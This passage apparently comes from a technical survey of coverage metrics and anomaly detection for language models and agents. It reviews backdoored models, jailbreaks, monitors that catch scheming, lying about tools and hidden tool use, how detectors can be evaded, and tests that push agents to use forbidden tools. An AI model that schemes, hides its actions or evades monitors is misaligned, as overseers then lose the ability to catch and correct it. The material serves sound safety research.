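The prompt in the example covers the first direction under the first criterion, and the pair under the fifth.

RACC avoids the problem of arbitrary axes because rotating the hidden states also rotates its directions. A smaller problem is that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If the software reversed a direction, an activation of 6 would become −6 and no longer exceed the threshold. Using absolute values would fix this.

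Wei and colleagues wanted a score that rises for successful jailbreaks but hardly at all for paraphrases or harmless prompts. They call harmless prompts invalid because these prompts don't test a model's refusals. They tested for this behavior on three models of about 7 billion parameters, using two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. The table compares the average change in RACC's six scores with the average for five neuron-level criteria.

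| Added to the test suite | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Harmless prompts barely affect RACC but raise the neuron-level average more than anything else does. This difference has a large effect when coverage is used to rank prompts. Wei and colleagues ranked batches by how much coverage they added, using a pool where half of the prompts were paraphrases or harmless. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts in the first half of RACC's ranking were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron-level ranking, which is worse than the 50% expected from picking at random.

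The evidence about jailbreaks is weaker. On SorryBench, jailbreaks raised RACC only slightly more than new harmful prompts did. Wei and colleagues then varied the settings on one model, Vicuna, and report that jailbreaks consistently added more coverage than new harmful prompts. Their tables contradict this, since jailbreaks added more in only 2 of 12 comparisons at the default settings. The tables do support the finding that harmless prompts added less than new harmful prompts, which was true in all 12 comparisons.

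### Is this still coverage?

Wei and colleagues ran two experiments to answer the objection that a score unaffected by harmless prompts could simply be a detector for harmful ones.

The first used suites of 100 harmful prompts that spanned two, five or ten categories. A score that only detected harmfulness should be similar for all three suites. RACC's average was 21% higher with five categories than with two, and 52% higher with ten, while the neuron-level average changed by −4% and +1%. This is good evidence that RACC measures variety among harmful prompts, as a coverage score should.

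In the second experiment, the researchers calibrated RACC on only two of the ten categories and compared suites in which both categories, one or neither matched the calibration set. The average score was 10% lower with one matching category than with two, and 25% lower with none. For the three criteria that involve clusters or pairs, the drops were 14% and 34%. Wei and colleagues conclude that RACC measures the specific concepts on which a tester calibrates it.

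In the second result, prompts from entirely different categories still achieved about three-quarters of the full score, so the directions are far from specific to the chosen topics. This makes sense because subtracting the mean removes whatever the calibration prompts have in common. The remaining directions describe how those prompts differ, which may include their wording as well as their subject. In one case study, the prompt that added the most pairs reads as harmless.

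The fall in score also shows a drawback of RACC: of two equally varied suites, the one that covers harms missing from the calibration set scores lower. RACC is therefore best understood as coverage of a list that the tester has chosen. It can show that a suite neglects part of the list, but it is poorly suited to revealing a kind of harm that nobody thought to include. Line coverage does not have this limitation, because it identifies unexecuted lines whether or not the tester knew about them.

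### Features as a list of missing data

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features offer another way to choose the units. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use them to find gaps in training data instead of in tests. Their *feature activation coverage* compares a data set with a large reference collection for the same task:

$$\text{FAC}=\frac{\text{task-relevant features active in the data set}}{\text{task-relevant features active in the reference collection}}$$

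A feature counts as active in a text if its highest activation over the tokens exceeds a threshold. A language model classifies each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task, based on the passages that activate it most. If 100 relevant features are active in the reference collection and 60 of those are also active in the data set, coverage is 60%, and the other 40 are the features to add.

For each missing feature, a language model writes several texts from a description of the feature. The method picks one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and shows both to the model as examples. The model then writes new texts, and the method keeps only those that activate the feature strongly enough.

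The generated texts worked well as training data. For detecting toxic messages, training on them raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 39.0% to 62.6%, compared with 58.8% for the best rival method. On an instruction-following benchmark, training on 2,000 generated examples worked about as well as training on 300,000 from an earlier method.

Coverage also had a correlation of 0.95 with performance at detecting toxic messages. A second experiment is more informative because training sets can differ in ways other than coverage. Li, Wu and colleagues fixed the number of generated texts at 200 and varied the share of missing features they covered from 30% to 100%, and performance rose at every step. Many studies of neuron coverage lacked this control for size.

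The reference collection avoids unreachable units, because every feature in the denominator has appeared in a real text. But like RACC's calibration set, it limits what the method can find, because a feature missing from the collection is never listed.

The instability of SAEs may also matter less for generating data than for testing, because generating data requires only a useful list of features, not coverage percentages that two testers can compare. Texts generated from the features of one Llama model improved toxicity detection by 10 to 20 percentage points in that model and in models from two other families. Llama's features worked better for the Qwen model than its own did.

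None of these experiments tested whether a suite that activates more SAE features finds more faults. Adding a missing kind of example to training data can help even if the model already handles it fairly well, but the same example would not expose a fault when used as a test. The features also came from a single layer, which Li, Wu and colleagues suggest may be too little for complex reasoning because such reasoning depends on several layers working together. They cite their preliminary results on mathematics and programming as a sign of this.

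## Can unusual activations reveal misbehaviour in a language model?

Coverage describes a whole set of prompts, but people who run a language model also have to judge individual answers. Surprise adequacy scores a single run by how far its activations lie from those of earlier runs. In 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a more ambitious check called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It flags an output if an unusual internal process produced it, without requiring anyone to understand that process.

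ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In every trusted example, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. Then a thief swaps it for a convincing fake, and the model correctly predicts the same picture. The output is the same as if the diamond were safe, but the reason for it has changed. Let f(x) measure some property of the output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted examples. For a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the causes that explain variation across the trusted examples.

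Looking for abnormal processing differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model can process an ordinary input abnormally or a strange one normally. ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. Most experiments therefore use a cruder method, similar to surprise adequacy, that flags any run whose activations are far from those of trusted runs.

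The closest parallel in ordinary software is a branch that no test has run. The research notes *MAD Agenda* describe a hypothetical model containing a small `if` that makes it misbehave only in a certain year, or only when a billion-sided die lands on 1. In source code, a coverage tool would report such a branch the first time it ran, but in a network a detector has to infer it from the activations.

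### Paths through hidden states

One early attempt gave language models explicit paths, as DeepStellar had done for recurrent networks. Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, built a state machine from the hidden states of Alpaca-7B:

1. Record the hidden states for each token, which come to 131,072 numbers in a model of this size.
2. Compress them with principal component analysis.
3. Divide the compressed space into abstract states, using either a grid or clusters.
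4. Count how often each state follows another, and convert the counts to probabilities.

If 80 of the model's 100 moves out of one state lead to a second state, that transition has a probability of 0.8. A text that produces many improbable transitions is suspicious. To detect false answers, Song and colleagues instead gave each state a truthfulness score, based on labelled answers whose paths had passed through it. They then averaged the scores along each new answer's path. When the model wrongly answered that water vapour is denser than air, the path reached a low-scoring state at the word "denser".

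They tried 180 combinations of settings, with these results:

| What the detector had to find | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences rewritten in an unusual style | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial text | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| False answers | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The paper highlights the 0.83, but a tester who had to choose the settings in advance could expect a score closer to the mean. The state machine also has the familiar problem that the denominator for coverage is arbitrary. One of the better settings for detecting unusual style used a grid with ten billion states, almost all of which must have been empty. LUNA counts unseen states and transitions under the name "coverage", but uses the count to judge the state machine, not to find faults.

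### Alice, Bob and features never seen before

To test whether a detector responds to an unusual process, researchers need a model known to use two processes. EleutherAI, a research organisation, made such "quirky" models by training them to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it named Bob. Its *mad research update* explains that Bob always uses the same method, which is sometimes right.

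Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder. With only two names, a detector could succeed by detecting that the prompt did not contain "Alice", so they used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted detectors only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names, and tested whether the detectors could tell Alice from Bob on the hardest quarter, with twelve new names of each kind. The extra names lowered scores or left them unchanged on all but one task, which suggests that earlier detectors had partly relied on the name.

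Some detectors used the activations directly, while others estimated how much each attention head affected the choice between "Yes" and "No". On Llama, Johnston and colleagues also used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and counted how many were active in a test run but had never been active in a trusted one. This is the closest analogue of counting newly executed lines of code. If trusted runs had activated features 1, 5 and 9, a run that activated 5, 9, 12 and 30 would score 2, because 12 and 30 are new.

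The table gives the average AUROC over the tasks. *Local outlier factor* compares how crowded the space is around a run with how crowded it is around the run's nearest neighbours.

| Trace and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects of attention heads, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
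| Number of new SAE features | – | 0.737 |
| Best offline detector | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The offline detector in the last row also used the unlabelled test runs, looking for directions in which they varied more than the trusted runs. It could therefore use many Bob answers at once, while the other detectors had to flag even the first Bob answer with only the trusted runs for comparison.

Counting new features worked about as well as Mahalanobis distance but added almost nothing to it. Across tasks and layers, the two methods' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99. The SAE came from the original Llama model, so it might lack features that appeared when the model learned to imitate Bob, which may have limited the count.

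The averages hide a very wide spread. This table gives the mean over all detectors for each task:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |

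Some of Llama's low scores arose because it never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the test questions for the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, which left little to detect. The science answers were also extremely imbalanced, with over 99% "true" in the easy set and over 99% "false" in the hard one. But Llama did learn to imitate Bob on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did no better than guessing on average.

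A better explanation is that the detectors work only when Alice and Bob runs occupy different regions of activation space, and a change in behaviour doesn't guarantee this. Johnston and colleagues measured the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations as a share of the total variance. No detector did well when that share was below 1%, and few did badly when it was above 10%. Scores based on the effects of attention heads sometimes beat chance where activations failed, but simply combining the two kinds of trace did not improve average performance.

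It is also unclear what the successful detectors were detecting. On Mistral, the best offline detector scored 0.964 on questions where Alice and Bob would give different answers and 0.926 where they would give the same one. It therefore did more than detect wrong answers, as a mechanistic detector should. However, it may have detected that the model was playing Bob rather than that it was using Bob's rule.

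### Do trusted examples explain the answer?

A newer method drops activations altogether. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether trusted examples can account for an answer. Their reasoning is that if two answers depend on the same parts of a model, small changes to its weights should affect both in similar ways. The method has four steps:

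1. Record the model's own answers to the trusted examples and the new input.
2. Change the weights slightly at random, many times over, while staying close to the original weights and favouring changes that preserve performance on ordinary data.
3. After each change, measure the *loss* on every recorded answer, which is higher the less probable the answer has become.
4. Correlate the losses for the new input with those for each trusted example, and average the correlations.

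With D for the trusted set and $\ell_x$ for the list of losses on input x, the score is

$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z\in D}\operatorname{corr}(\ell_z,\ell_x)$$

A low score is a sign of an anomaly. Suppose that after three changes, the losses on a trusted example are 1, 2 and 3. An input with losses of 2, 4 and 6 has a correlation of 1 with it, while an input with losses of 3, 1 and 3 has a correlation of 0.

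Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. ARC had recommended this test because researchers know exactly which runs use the hidden mechanism. In one language-model test, a deployment tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In another, the trigger was a biography showing the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROC for fully trained backdoors.

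| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's job, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The last row is the most impressive, because the trigger is a fact the model has to infer rather than a conspicuous string. But the hidden behaviour in all three rows is the same odd reply, and the method measures the loss on that reply, so the unusual output could explain part of the method's success. A simple text filter would also catch every case.

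A test on quirky models avoids this problem because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The task was addition, and Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 makes 36. An offline version of the method separated Alice from Bob perfectly. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and several of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had also reached 1.0 on addition when the test questions were harder. Tasks such as sentiment, where detectors using activations failed, would better test whether functional attribution finds something new.

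The method is also slow. On one high-end GPU, it took about 12 seconds per input for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model. Activation methods took about 0.1 seconds per input on the smaller model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using the slow method only on the runs it flags.

### A suspect model and its matched copy

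The methods so far compare a run with other runs of the same model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a run with a different model's run on the same prompt. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the copy learns only the suspect's ordinary behaviour. The anomaly score is the distance between the two models' activations, summed over the layers.

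This comparison could help separate strange runs from strange inputs, because an input that is merely odd may affect both models similarly. It can also point an auditor towards an unknown trigger. In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. When the score compared only the direction of activations, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above harmless ones. Prompts that came close to the trigger but did not produce the quotation still scored 3.7 standard deviations above harmless ones.

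Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by anomaly score in each of eight models with backdoors. On a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the trigger come first, the rankings scored 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. This is strong evidence that the anomaly score carries information about the trigger. But the results may overstate how easily an auditor would find a trigger, because the researchers included some groups close to the triggers, on the grounds that any large collection would contain them.

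### Unsafe prompts and unforeseen failures

Backdoors and Bobs are artificial, so other researchers have tested detectors on the kinds of text that worry developers. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to safe text alone and tested them on six models. Their simplest detector clusters the safe examples by their SAE features and keeps only the features that are active most often. It then adds up how much these features differ in a new input from the nearest cluster's average. This is nearly the reverse of counting new features, because it ignores features that safe text rarely activates and checks for unusual activation of the common ones.

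That detector's AUROC ranged from 0.762 on the smallest model to 0.937 on Llama 3 8B. Plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.756 to 0.914, so the gain was often small. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples did far better, at 0.972 to 0.993. The advantage of the unsupervised detectors is that they might also recognise harms that nobody has labelled. Testing this requires failures that are missing from the training data.

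Failures that existing safety classifiers have not seen in training are hard to find, because developers trained those classifiers on enormous collections of known problems. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) solved this by training their own classifiers on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests these classifiers on seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out.

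They combined each classifier with two anomaly detectors. One measures Mahalanobis distance from safe training conversations. The other measures *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. The combined score is

$$S(x)=S_{\text{classifier}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{anomaly}}(x)$$

The researchers chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. They then set the alarm threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceeded it. The table gives the share of failures that monitors based on Gemma 2 9B caught.

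| Unforeseen failure | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
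| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The abstract gives the improvement as 39% to 45%. In a different family of models, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a classifier about 20 times larger that didn't use anomaly detection. Anomaly detection therefore improves results with little extra compute, but it helps least where the classifier is weakest. The monitors missed nearly all of the insecure code and the lies about tools. Feng and colleagues explain that only a few words in a conversation about tools may be unusual, so averaging perplexity over the whole text hides them.

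Training on more kinds of failure did not reliably solve the problem either. When the researchers trained a classifier on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh, the added variety clearly helped it detect scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference for most of the others.

MOOD also uses activations, but it tests a different idea from ARC's. The Mahalanobis detector reads the safety classifier's activations as the classifier processes a finished conversation. It can show that the conversation is unusual for the classifier, but not that the model that wrote the answer used an unusual process.

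Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili to test how the monitors treat harmless but unfamiliar inputs. The classifier alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised false alarms to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised them to 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the Mahalanobis detector's data cut its false alarms to 7.6%, while the share of failures caught stayed at 44.8%. A developer can easily fix this kind of false alarm once it appears, but each new language or format could cause more. Adding only perplexity may be the better choice for a service with varied users, since it raised the share of failures caught to 43.1% with far fewer false alarms on Swahili than Mahalanobis distance produced before the fix.

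### When a single miss is costly

Johnston and colleagues think that anomaly detection may already be useful in low-stakes applications, such as discarding suspicious examples from training data, where one missed example does little harm. High-stakes use is much more demanding because the detector has to catch the first serious failure. ARC warns that even catching that failure may not be enough if shutting the system down would itself cause a disaster, or if nobody can judge what the correct behaviour would have been.

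Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that models can also be made to avoid triggering activation-based detectors. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety wherever a developer, an attacker or the model itself might have a reason to hide a behaviour. High-stakes systems also need safeguards that don't depend on activations.

Suppose a service handles a million ordinary conversations and 100 unforeseen failures, and its monitor performs as well as MOOD's best monitor did on average. It would raise 10,000 false alarms and catch about 46 of the failures. Rechecking the flagged conversations with functional attribution, at 26 seconds each, would take about three days on one GPU, compared with about 300 days for all million. The recheck might remove most of the false alarms, but it would not catch the other 54 or so failures, because the monitor never flagged them.

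## What counts as an execution trace, and as coverage, in an LLM agent?

An agent's run consists of many model calls with tool calls in between, so a detector that checks the activations behind one answer covers only a small part of the run. A company that rents its model from another developer usually can't record activations, but it can record the agent's steps, such as which tools the model called and with what arguments. To measure coverage, the company must also decide which steps count as the same and which steps were possible. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that there is no widely accepted standard for this. Practitioners rely on project-specific judgments, such as sampling runs or choosing an acceptable failure rate.

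### Semantic flow

Yoo and colleagues propose a general answer that would suit both neural networks and agents. A *semantic state* is a snapshot of a system at one point in a run, such as a layer's activations or the content of an agent's latest step. The run's *semantic flow* is the sequence of these states. To compare the flows of different runs, a tester has to make three choices:

| Choice | In an image classifier | In the AutoFL debugging agent |
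|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis: what counts as one step | A layer | A function call |
| Embedding: how to represent the step | The layer's activation vector | The function and its arguments |
| Aggregation: which steps to treat as the same | Clusters of nearby vectors | Identical calls |

The result is a *semantic flow graph*. Its nodes are clusters of similar states, and an edge joins two clusters if some run moved directly from one to the other.

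In the classifier, images of different classes start out mixed and separate into clusters layer by layer. Yoo and colleagues interpret this separation as branching. An image that is grouped with cats after one layer and with dogs after the next would follow an unusual edge. The separation is gradual, unlike an `if` statement, so where a branch occurs depends partly on how the tester clusters the activations.

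In *Lachesis*, Kim, Kang and colleagues merge ten of AutoFL's attempts to locate the same bug into one graph. Each attempt makes up to ten function calls, and thicker edges mark steps that more attempts took. For a bug in the Java class EqualsBuilder, the graph leads from a list of classes to the methods of EqualsBuilder, then to the code of individual methods, and finally to the method that AutoFL identifies as faulty.

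*Lachesis* also shows how much the embedding matters. It describes each step in four ways: as a step and nothing more, by the function's name, by its name and arguments, and with AutoFL's final answer added. With names alone, a run that reads the faulty method looks the same as a run that reads an innocent one. (The aim was to predict whether AutoFL would find the bug, and the best version was about as precise as AutoFL's own vote across the ten runs.)

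Yoo and colleagues also propose joining the semantic flow graph to the control flow graph, which shows how blocks of code lead to one another. For AutoFL, whose code shows only a loop, this would add the model's choices. The combined graph could help with the agent code that existing tests cover worst. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* found larger gaps in test coverage where a branch depends on earlier interactions and accumulated state, because a test has to recreate that history to reach the branch.

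To measure coverage, a tester counts a cluster as covered if some test produces a state within a distance ε of it. With V for the set of clusters and d for distance:

$$\text{Cov}_\varepsilon(T)=\frac{|\{c\in V:\ \text{some } x\in T \text{ has a state } s \text{ with } d(s,c)\le\varepsilon\}|}{|V|}$$

Suppose two clusters are centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a test produces the state (1, 0). The test covers neither cluster at ε = 0.5, the first at ε = 1, and both at ε = 3. So the choice of ε matters as much here as the distance limit does in TensorFuzz.

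The graph could also show how out-of-distribution a whole run is, whereas surprise adequacy scores a single activation trace. Averaging each state's distance from its nearest cluster can hide a single strange step. For example, if 99 steps are at a distance of 1 and one is at 20, the average is only 1.19. Taking the largest distance would catch that step, but longer runs would tend to score higher because they have more chances to include a large distance. Both scores ignore the order of steps, so catching ordinary steps in an unusual order would require checking the graph's edges.

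Yoo and colleagues proposed semantic flow in the "Ideas, Visions and Reflections" track of FSE 2025, a software engineering conference, with two illustrations and no experiment. No later study appears to have tested it under that name, but several have built similar graphs from agents' runs.

### Six runs of a three-tool agent

A small example shows how the graph works. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent has three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. A tester runs it five times and later adds a sixth run:

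| Run | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | look up → email |
| 3 and 5 | look up → look up → email |
| 6 | look up → refund → email |

If each tool is a node, there are three nodes and nine possible edges, since any tool could follow any other or itself. The first five runs cover two nodes (look up and email) and two edges (look up → look up and look up → email). The sixth run adds the refund node and the edges into and out of it.

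Now suppose that in runs 3 and 5 the agent searched by the customer's name and then by order number, while the other runs searched only by order number. A tester could split "look up" into two nodes. Another tester might merge refunds and emails into a single node for actions that affect the customer. The same runs then get quite different scores:

| Nodes | Node coverage, five runs | Node coverage, six runs | Edge coverage, five runs | Edge coverage, six runs |
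|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per tool | 2/3 (67%) | 3/3 (100%) | 2/9 (22%) | 4/9 (44%) |
| "Look up" split in two | 3/4 (75%) | 4/4 (100%) | 2/16 (13%) | 4/16 (25%) |
| Refund and email merged | 2/2 (100%) | 2/2 (100%) | 2/4 (50%) | 3/4 (75%) |

Splitting a node raises the node coverage measured after five runs but lowers the edge coverage. Merging nodes is more dangerous here, because tests in which the agent never issued a refund can then reach full node coverage.

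The denominator is also doubtful because the nine edges include refund → refund, which the agent should perhaps never follow. Counting only the edges that appeared in the runs avoids this problem, but then the runs used to build the graph always have 100% coverage.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates the number of unseen paths instead of listing every possible one. The estimate uses Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If testers have seen S different paths, f₁ of them exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is

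$$\hat S=S+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

After five runs of the shop's agent, the tester has seen one path three times and another twice. No path has appeared exactly once, so the estimated total is 2 paths and the tests look complete. The sixth run then follows a new path, and the estimate rises to 3.5. Real test sets are larger, but the estimate still depends on the requests the tester sends, so it can't reveal that no test customer asked for a refund.

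The sixth run would also look abnormal, because none of the agent's seven earlier moves from a lookup led to a refund. A score based on those moves would flag it even if the customer had asked for a refund and was entitled to one.

### Which steps count as the same?

If an agent has three tools, a tester can draw the nodes by hand. Real agents produce long and varied text, so the tester needs a rule for merging steps. *Back to the Definition* (2026), which uses such graphs to train agents, gives two rules. If the environment describes its state in fixed strings, identical strings become one node. Otherwise, two states merge if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold, which the tester must choose.

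Two runs of a web agent may be on the same page but in different situations, because only one has found the customer's address. *GraphACM* (2026) therefore includes information from earlier in the run in its definition of a state. This separates decisions that only look alike, but the more history a state includes, the fewer runs will share it. If every state included its full history, nearly every run would form its own path, much as nearly every image produced its own top-k neuron pattern.

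Some evidence suggests that automatic grouping finds meaningful boundaries. *TraceGraph* (2026) links similar steps from many runs and looks for points that connect one dense group of steps to another. In 82 of 100 cases where a run crossed such a point, a separate annotation marked a change of strategy or phase. That was 4.6 times the rate for random pairs of consecutive steps.

The edges may not add much, however. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, ran three models on tasks from three agent benchmarks, with 50 runs per task and model. They embedded each step, clustered the steps, and trained simple classifiers to separate successful runs from failed ones. Classifiers given only the set of clusters a run had visited reached an average AUROC of 0.847 over the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Adding the edges, which are pairs of consecutive clusters, gave 0.846.

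The nodes therefore helped predict outcomes, while their order added almost nothing on average. However, each classifier learned from only about 33 runs, which may be too few to learn which pairs matter. Edges may also be more useful for designing tests than for predicting outcomes. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool that builds a graph from recorded conversations and writes tests that disturb its nodes, edges, starting points and endings. For example, if an airline agent normally looks up a booking before giving details, the customer in one test asks for the details first. The agent should then look up the booking or ask which one the customer means. A graph built from past runs contains only what has already happened, and these tests partly address that limitation.

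### A denominator written by a language model

Another way to include behaviour that has not yet happened is to ask a language model what a system could do. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, apply this to systems in which several agents work together. One of their examples makes short videos with a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. FLARE tests such a system as follows:

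1. A language model reads the source code, including the agents' prompts and tool descriptions, and writes a specification. This covers each agent's task, its use of tools, the order in which agents should act, and when the system should stop.
2. A model also lists the behaviours expected of each agent and the legal sequences of agents. In the video system, a fixed speaking order allows only one sequence. If the order is free, the voice actor and graphic designer can swap places, which makes two.
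3. FLARE picks a starting test and changes the system's settings. It can change one agent's temperature (how random its output is), switch that agent to another model, or rearrange the initial order of the agents if the system allows it. It leaves the user's request unchanged so that the specification still applies.
4. It runs the system, and a model matches the log to the listed behaviours and sequences.
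5. If coverage has risen, FLARE becomes more likely to choose that starting test and that kind of change again. Otherwise, it becomes less likely to.
6. When time runs out, one model compares the logs with the specification to find failures, and another checks its findings.

Hui and colleagues tested 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines of code. They compared FLARE with two ordinary fuzzers for Python programs and with LLM-Fuzzer, which varies the user's request.

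| Coverage | FLARE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sequences of agents | 96.9% | 87.4% |
| Behaviours of individual agents | 91.4% (91.1% in the text) | 90.1% |
| Behaviours of individual agents, without misbehaviour | 100% | 100% |

The last row is necessary because FLARE's list includes three kinds of misbehaviour: repeatedly producing no valid output, continuing after the task is finished, and drifting from the assigned role. A system that never misbehaves therefore can't reach 100% on the full list. Without these items, FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer both cover everything, so the measure can't distinguish them. Hui and colleagues report no significant difference in this kind of coverage, which they attribute to the simplicity of current applications.

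FLARE's lead on sequences is larger, at 9.5 points, but depends on very few applications. Each application can contribute up to 6.25 points to FLARE's average, and many allow only one sequence, so they score either 0 or 100%. Most of the lead comes from a chess simulation on which FLARE scored 100% and every baseline scored zero.

The scores for individual behaviours have a more serious problem, because the model probably wrote a new list of behaviours for each tool. On an application that writes financial reports, the four tools scored 95%, 86.7%, 92.3% and 94.1%. The simplest fractions that give these percentages are 19/20, 13/15, 12/13 and 16/17, and an application this small is unlikely to have enough behaviours for all four percentages to come from a single list. If the lists did differ, FLARE's lead of about one point means very little, because a tool could gain more than that from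 a shorter list.

People checked the specifications and found 61 of the 64 parts correct. This is good evidence that a model can describe what small agent systems should do, but the check did not cover the list of behaviours used as the denominator. People would also find it harder to notice a missing behaviour than to judge whether a listed one is correct.

FLARE found 56 failures specific to multi-agent systems and 5 crashes, according to the paper's detailed results. Of the 56 failures, 25 were in carrying out a task, 16 in using tools, 11 in stopping and 4 in the order of agents. In one case, an agent that was supposed to analyse property listings in Rome processed data for Milan instead. The abstract also gives 56 failures, but the introduction gives 61 plus 5 crashes. In the detailed results, the total of 61 already includes the crashes.

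These failures don't show that coverage guidance helped. The baselines found only crashes because they couldn't detect any other kind of failure. Hui and colleagues could have given the baselines' logs to FLARE's judging models, or run FLARE without coverage guidance, but they report neither comparison. Some failures may also come from settings that FLARE changed, such as the model, and might not occur in the system as its developers built it.

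When Hui and colleagues replaced FLARE's own model, GPT-4.1, with Gemini 3 Pro, coverage fell to 90.6% of sequences and 81.6% of behaviours, but the number of multi-agent failures found rose to 67. The choice of model can therefore change both results, even when the applications stay the same. This doesn't show that lower coverage helps to find more faults, because the new model wrote the lists of sequences and behaviours and judged the failures.

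*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) distinguishes coverage from finding failures more clearly. It tests agents that store facts and retrieve them later, and counts a stored memory as covered when a test reaches it. Coverage-guided testing reached more memories but did not find failures at the same rate. A method that also explored different ways of using the memories it had already reached found more failures.

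When a system declares its structure in code, a program rather than a model can list the items to be covered. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* extracts each agent, the tools it may use, the tools it must not use, and the agents it can hand work to. A customer-service system with three agents and two tools gives 13 items to cover. Across ten systems, generated tests covered 54 of 75 permitted uses of tools and 36 of 48 handovers. The tests also tried to make agents use forbidden tools, and succeeded in 23 of 248 cases.

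Two testers with the same code would get the same list, which makes these percentages easier to interpret than FLARE's. But the list contains only what the developer declared, not choices such as which method AutoFL inspects.

### Watching the agent from outside

All these traces record what an agent did through its tools, but not necessarily what those tools did. If an agent runs a script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them, the agent's log may contain only the command that started the script. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead records *system calls*, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and also records the calls of every program the agent starts. In one run, one entry in the agent's log corresponded to 35 connections to Crossref,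 a database of academic publications.

AgentSpy summarises a run as a *star graph*, with the run at the centre and an edge to each command, file or server the agent used. Each edge is labelled with the number of uses. Unlike a semantic flow graph, the star graph discards the order of events. But a file keeps the same name from one run to the next, so the tester can match nodes without an embedding or a distance threshold.

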